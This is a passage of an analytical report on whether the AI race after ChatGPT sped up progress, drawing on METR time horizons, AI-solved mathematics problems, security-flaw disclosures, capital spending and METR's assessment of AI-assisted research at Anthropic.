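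## Task length and solved mathematics problems

METR's time horizon goes back to 2019, and records of solved mathematics problems go back much further. Both can therefore provide a rate of progress from before the chatbot race, which the ECI cannot. The time horizon rises smoothly with ability, while the number of famous problems solved barely changed for decades and then jumped in 2026.

### How METR derives a time horizon

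METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert some data files takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

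Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and METR fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

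Here σ is the same function as in the ECI, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The ECI estimates a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on the human times.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In the original study, the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Assuming a ratio of five for GPT-5, *β* is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86, and the curve gives these chances:

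| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 30 hours | 10% |

These are averages over many tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

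### From seven months to four

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. They suspected a recent speed-up, because o3 was clearly above the trend and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. But they had little confidence in the faster rate, since only seven frontier models dated from 2024 and 2025.

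In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR then revised its measure in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimates for recent models were faster again:

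| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days | 5.9x |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5x |
| METR's revision | 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months | 8x |
| METR's revision | 2025 | About 3 months | 16x |

The two estimates for 2024 differ considerably, as expected with so few models. Still, every estimate for recent models is faster than the long-run rate, even though that rate includes some of the fast years.

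### Three models from before ChatGPT

Only three frontier models in the original series are older than ChatGPT: GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from before 2022, and GPT-3.5, from March 2022.

The long-run slope depends heavily on GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they are much older than the other models. They account for roughly two-thirds of the spread in release dates, measured by squared distance from the average. But a moderate error in one of them would not change the result much. If GPT-2's true horizon were four seconds instead of two, the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 220.

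The quality of the early measurements is a bigger worry. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the original dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, growth before the race would look faster than it was, which could hide a later speed-up. METR also wrote 66 single-step tasks, each taking people 30 seconds or less, to measure models from before 2023. The early part of the series therefore tests a rather different skill from the later part.

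Kwa and colleagues checked this by leaving out the short tasks and looking only at 2023 to 2025. They found that growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, doubling about every 170 days. The old slope is therefore not just a product of the short tasks.

### A break in 2022–2023 or in 2024

Three models are too few to estimate the rate before the race well. If a typical model lies within a factor of two of the trend, a slope fitted to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 has a 90% interval of about 0.75 doublings a year either way. Centred on the long-run rate of 1.8 doublings a year, the interval runs from about 1 to 2.5, which includes growth almost as fast as in 2024.

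The data for 2023 are no better. The only frontier models from that year in the original series are versions of GPT-4. The first version already existed when the race began, so the race could not have caused a jump that appears with it.

The limited evidence favours 2024 as the date of the speed-up. The average growth rate from 2023 to 2025 is roughly midway between the long-run rate and the rate for 2024 alone. It should be about as fast as the 2024 rate if growth had moved to its new rate at the start of 2023. The forum post that dated METR's change to April 2024 also repeated its fit thousands of times, each time with a random fifth of the models removed. Half of the estimated breaks fell between late February and early May 2024, but the middle 90% ran from January 2023 to May 2024, so a break soon after ChatGPT's release is unlikely but not impossible. The separate trend lines that Epoch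 AI fitted to reasoning models and to other models also point to 2024, as does the bend in the ECI.

The scale may have shifted the date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises by a constant amount each time the human completion time doubles. It mostly does, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

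A horizon that started at GPT-2's two seconds and doubled every 207 days would have crossed this flat stretch between June 2022 and September 2024. A small gain in ability during that period could produce a large gain in horizon, so the early part of the 2024 speed-up may be exaggerated. The same correction makes the later speed-up more impressive, because models kept doubling their horizons quickly after passing 30 minutes, when each doubling required a bigger improvement in ability.

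### Few long tasks and a narrow range of work

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which left few to distinguish one model from another. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting lowered this to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The central estimates imply that the horizon more than doubled in that time, but the bottom of the interval implies almost no progress. Cotra adds that METR had to guess human completion times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

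METR now warns that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The series is therefore least reliable at the horizons needed to tell whether growth sped up again in 2026.

Errors that shift every time horizon by the same factor matter less for dating a break in the trend than errors that change over time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the times humans took on the tasks as uncertain instead of exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their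 times would make those tasks look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels. Success on such tasks can also overstate practical usefulness. One study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

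METR tried to address both problems by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The update is evidence that models are still improving quickly at the kind of work METR has always measured. It is much weaker evidence on whether their judgment ever began improving at a different pace, because METR has no comparable tasks from the years around 2022.

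### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Open mathematics problems avoid some of these difficulties because nobody wrote them to suit the models of a particular year, and they stay hard until someone solves them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. AI systems, or mathematicians using them, solved 32 of the 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was below one a year and the most in any year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

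A ranking by mentions favours old and famous problems, and it can favour recently solved ones if it includes papers written after the solution. But neither bias could explain a jump as large as the one in 2026. Another ranking also shows a large jump. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October alone covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had rated most important.

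Nothing similar happened after ChatGPT's release, since no year from 2023 to 2025 had more than four solutions. But a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. At the old rate, about three of the 100 problems would have been solved in those three years. If the rate had doubled, a test at the usual 5% level would have detected the change only about one time in three.

Models early in the race were far from capable of research mathematics. djbinder recalls people mocking them a few years ago because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. A model had to be better still to solve any of a list of problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities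 could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the 2026 results, that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required".

### How steady progress can produce a sudden jump

Such a list records no progress at all until a model gets past the point where people are stuck. A simple example shows how abrupt the change can then be. Suppose each of 100 open problems needs a proof with 50 steps, and a single wrong step ruins the proof. A model's error rate per step halves every year, which is perfectly steady progress on a logarithmic scale. Its chance of completing a proof is (1 − error rate)⁵⁰:

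| Year | Error rate per step | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 2 |
| 2 | 4% | 13 |
| 3 | 2% | 36 |
| 4 | 1% | 61 |

The model improved at the same rate throughout, although the last column alone would suggest that AI mathematics suddenly sped up in year 2. The count would later grow more slowly as the easier problems ran out, again without any change in the model's rate of improvement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the same general point that a small step in a score can correspond to a huge practical change, or the reverse.

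Repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. A correct proof is valuable even after many failed attempts, provided someone can identify it. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of solving the problem. If each has a 1% chance, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Attempts have also become cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computation for each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000.

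The timing of the solutions partly reflects when OpenAI chose to attempt the problems. It gave its model about 4,000 problems, reported full or partial solutions to 372 of them and published the results on one day. An earlier, smaller effort with the same model would have produced fewer solutions, spread over more time. The results do not depend on a single technique, such as searching for counterexamples. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results, according to Leech and colleagues. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade.

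The jump is thus strong evidence that models crossed an important threshold in 2026, but weak evidence about how fast they were improving at the time, because it is compatible with both steady progress since before the race and a large acceleration in 2024 or 2026.

### Software flaws, mathematics and algorithms

Not all other kinds of discovery have shown the same pattern as mathematics. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared public records from several fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

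The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of security flaws:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

These counts may overstate the change. Reports of more serious flaws also sped up, but generally by less, and METR suggests that people may simply be spending much more on searching for flaws. The security firm VulnCheck found that disclosures grew 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew only 10%. That gap may still close, because attacks can follow disclosure by months or years.

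For mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration but called the evidence weak. AI had helped to solve only three problems from the well-known lists, and the value of its other contributions was hard to quantify. This assessment came two months before OpenAI's October release. METR's older data are more useful for judging whether progress sped up after late 2022. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, at a steady rate of just under two a year, with no visible change after ChatGPT's release. Solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős did become more frequent in 2024, but METR had no good explanation for this, and the dates are unreliable. Papers are an even poorer guide. The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month. However, *Where is the acceleration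 of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that papers since November 2022 contain more theorems, figures or tables each.

METR found no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. AI has set some records in two competitions to train small neural networks as fast as possible, but the improvements were not unusually large. The lack of a clear acceleration is surprising because a computer can check such improvements about as easily as it can check a proof.

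Companies' secrecy about their training methods may hide some improvements. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reveals little, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the inspectors found most informative.

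## Whether the race caused the changes

Chip sales surged in 2023, capital spending and benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, and the prediction error of OpenAI's base models started to fall steeply in 2026. If the race caused any of these changes, that change would have been smaller, later or absent without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the race, so the answer depends on estimates of what companies would otherwise have done and on evidence about why they acted as they did.

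### Spending without ChatGPT's success

Capital spending is the easiest quantity to estimate because its earlier growth is roughly known. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $155 billion in 2023. The table compares their later spending with what they would have spent if it had kept growing about 25% a year, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 25% a year | 194 | 242 | 303 |
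| Actual spending or guidance | 251 | 416 | about 730 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The difference over the three years is about $660 billion. The companies would probably have spent most of that even if ChatGPT had flopped, because GPT-4 already existed and Pichai thought Google was a few months from launching its own chatbot. If the same boom had started three months later, spending that grows 66% a year would have been about 12% lower at any time. That is roughly $170 billion, a quarter of the difference. The rest is due to the race in general, or to whatever else made AI look like a good investment.

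People were arguing about this within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Some people concerned about AI safety thought this work had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous progress. A critic in the replies, whom Christiano calls Oliver, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had revealed a gap between what models could do and what people believed they could, and that this gap would have closed anyway, "if not now then probably at the GPT-4 release". He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

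Their estimates were fairly close. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size, if it lasted, would bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) one or two weeks sooner. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, he guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver guessed 8 to 16, because much of the new money would go directly into frontier research and because there was some chance of a far larger effect on the race.

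Another commenter thought Oliver's total was much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. That looks closer in hindsight, since buyers worldwide spent $39 billion on AI chips in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase on $50 billion. Scaling up Christiano's guess in proportion gives eight to ten weeks, which is within Oliver's range.

The race made no visible difference to the growth of training compute up to mid-2025, unless that growth would have slowed without the race. In 2022, Lohn and Musser expected it to slow.

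### From competition to capability

The race could affect capability only indirectly. Competition leads companies to reassign staff and spend more on chips, researchers use the chips for experiments, and some of those experiments lead to better models.

| Step | Most direct evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competition moves staff | Google's memo and reassignments in December 2022 | No measure of how much the moves achieved |
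| Competition raises spending | Capex growth rose from about 25% to over 60% a year | Better models also attract money |
| Money buys chips | Spending on AI chips quadrupled during 2023 | Nvidia's H100 arrived at the same time |
| Chips go to experiments | Final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | No comparable figure from before the race |
| Experiments improve models | Estimates of the compute needed to develop published methods | Companies keep their newest methods secret |

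There is a good case that the race changed staffing and spending, because Google moved staff and chip buyers raised their spending before most of the model improvements that might otherwise have justified it. The case that the race then sped up progress relies mainly on plausibility. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that steep industrial competition was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, but this is a judgment about how companies behave, and it includes no estimate of how much slower progress would have been without that competition.

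Revenue also pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models that bring in more revenue. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. A company might have spent more in 2025 because its models had become useful, even without a serious rival. The early chip purchases are therefore better evidence of a race effect than the much larger sums spent later.

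Nor does competition always push capability up, as OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 suggests.

### Plans and research from before the race

Companies had made many of the important decisions before November 2022. Microsoft had funded OpenAI since 2019, OpenAI had been rebuilding its training systems since about 2021, and Nvidia had designed the H100. These decisions could explain the models of 2023 and much of the growth in training compute, but they explain the scale of later spending less well.

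Reasoning models are a more serious problem for the race hypothesis, because they are the best-supported explanation for the faster rise in benchmark scores from 2024 and researchers might have developed them without the race. The history of RLHF shows that this kind of research can start without commercial competition. Christiano worked on a language-model prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team finished its first such project in 2019, and Christiano's schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He wanted a basic method working so that researchers could study harder safety problems. He also argued that the more useful such a method becomes, the more certain it is that somebody will develop it.

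Oliver was less confident that someone else would have done it. He pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came partly from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Oliver cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and which people in the discussion believed was trained without RLHF. Others blamed Bing's behavior on poor training data. If Christiano was right, a rival could have set off the race by offering an existing model through a better interface.

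Reasoning training spread faster than RLHF had. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five months after OpenAI released o1-preview. That is about as fast as a company could train and release a new model on chips it already had, so Anthropic may well have been working on the method before it saw OpenAI's results. If so, reasoning models would probably have arrived in 2025 even without OpenAI.

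But the race may have paid for the research at both companies. The last stage of training o1 was probably cheap compared with pretraining, but the failed experiments that led to the method could have used far more compute. No company has disclosed how much. Tadepalli's formula, in which the pace of research depends on research compute to the power of 0.45, gives a rough sense of the possible effect. The low case below assumes that the race raised research compute as much as it raised capex in 2024, and the high case assumes that research compute rose as much as chip sales did in 2023:

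| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, compared with no race | 1.3x | 2.4x |
| Pace of research, compared with no race | 1.13x | 1.48x |
| Research done in the 20 months before o1, at the old pace | 23 months | 30 months |
| Time gained | 3 months | 10 months |

These gains are probably too high in one respect, because the calculation assumes that researchers had all the extra chips from January 2023. But it also leaves out extra hiring, which would raise them. Either way, money alone would have sped up research by less than the 1.85-fold increase that Epoch found in the growth of benchmark scores. The two rates measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the speed-up of 2024 needed a particular discovery as well as a bigger budget. Money from the race could have brought that discovery forward by some months even if it didn't make the discovery possible.

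### Whether early spending borrows from later growth

If companies spend heavily now, they may reach a limit sooner and have to grow more slowly afterwards. Christiano similarly thought that holding back scaling would lead to faster scaling later, starting from a lower level of spending, and that this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

Suppose investors will never spend more than 64 units on a training run. Without a race, spending starts at 1 and doubles every year. With a race, it quadruples every year until it reaches the limit:

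| Year | Without the race | With the race | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

If growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its old rate, the quantity stays permanently above its old trend. Here, the lead disappears by year 6 because growth after the burst is slower than it would have been without a race. A slowdown therefore shows that growth was borrowed from later years only if growth falls below its old rate.

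By that standard, there is no sign of borrowing in the spending data yet. Growth in chip sales has slowed a lot since the 2023 surge, but at about 2.5x a year it is still slightly above the 2.3x annual growth in Nvidia's installed computing power from 2019 to 2024. The four companies' capital spending has grown faster each year since 2023. Spending may be nearing a limit, though, since Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds the cash its business generates.

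Reinforcement learning could produce a similar pattern in capability. It began as a small part of training, so a developer could increase it tenfold by raising its share of a fixed compute budget from 5% to 50%. Once its share is that large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons* found that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024, and for this reason predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared on Epoch's index by August 2026, when reasoning models were still close to their faster trend.

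Todd considered the same explanation for Anthropic's Mythos, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Anthropic might therefore have increased training compute by an amount it could not repeat, bringing later capabilities forward. METR has since looked at internal data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

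### Comparing companies, fields and countries

Comparing chatbots with another field of AI can help separate the race's effect from other causes. For example, suppose annual growth rises from 4x to 8x for chatbots and from 3x to 4.5x in the other field. The growth factor is multiplied by 2 for chatbots and by 1.5 in the other field, so the race's estimated effect is a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.3. This estimate is valid only if the race did not affect the other field and the growth factors in both fields would otherwise have changed in the same proportion.

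The leading companies' scores began to rise faster at different times, which a race that affected them all from the same day would not explain by itself. Google is perhaps the best single test of the race hypothesis because its response to ChatGPT is the best documented, and Epoch found no decisive evidence that Google's training compute began to grow faster. Because all these companies were in the race, comparing them can show how their responses differed, but not what would have happened without competition.

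Fields outside chatbots are more promising comparisons, but they are harder to separate from the race. The steady improvement of the chess program Stockfish is some evidence against a general acceleration in software after 2022, but chess never attracted comparable investment, and an old program may have less room to improve. Other fields, such as image generation and robotics, use many of the same chips and methods as chatbots. Comparing chatbots with these fields would understate the race's effect if money from the race helped them too, and overstate it if chatbot companies took their researchers and chips.

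Chinese developers provide a test of how much computing power matters. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies took part in the race but could not buy the same hardware. They have set no records on Epoch's index since 2023, but DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview. R1 makes it harder to argue that reasoning training required the largest budgets, although DeepSeek was following a rival that had already shown the approach could work. The restrictions also began at almost the same time as the race, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

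### AI-assisted research in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI systems were doing some of the work of improving AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic found that code output had been flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could both suggest and run code, and rose more steeply in 2026. This assistance came too late to explain the speed-up of 2024.

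Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, the increase would still mean researchers' output had more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. *My picture of the present in AI* gives lower estimates for the speed-up in research engineering, about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x by April. Because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, Todd estimated that a 1.6x increase in their productivity would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2x.

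METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure the effect. The investigators did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models. They compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
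| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| The same, with other methods of analysis | | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | |
| METR's overall judgment, for October 2026 | About 2x | 1.3x to 3x would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate Anthropic's recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

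In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, though he thinks the internal models rule that out. The internal models do make a lasting change more likely, but they cover only a few months.

If progress is now twice as fast and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, progress without AI's help would be only 1.2 times as fast as before. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than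 AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% guess implies that AI was helping researchers far more than the April estimates suggest. Cotra calculates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas run out sooner. Todd's figures, in which 1.6x faster work gives 1.2x faster progress, imply that doubling progress takes about 6x faster work. Anthropic's staff estimated 12x in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Either AI's help grew enormously between April and October, or the April estimates were too low, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

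Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below a doubling and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

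Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, saying the details could help other developers go faster. So competition is one reason the public cannot see the evidence about what caused the acceleration. Even full disclosure might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

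AI assistance and the race are also only partly competing explanations. Companies compete to sell coding tools, and the same models that write customers' software help to build the next model. If competition made those models arrive sooner, it contributed indirectly to any acceleration they caused. The extra compute for experiments is more directly linked to spending on the race. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so Tadepalli may still be right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.
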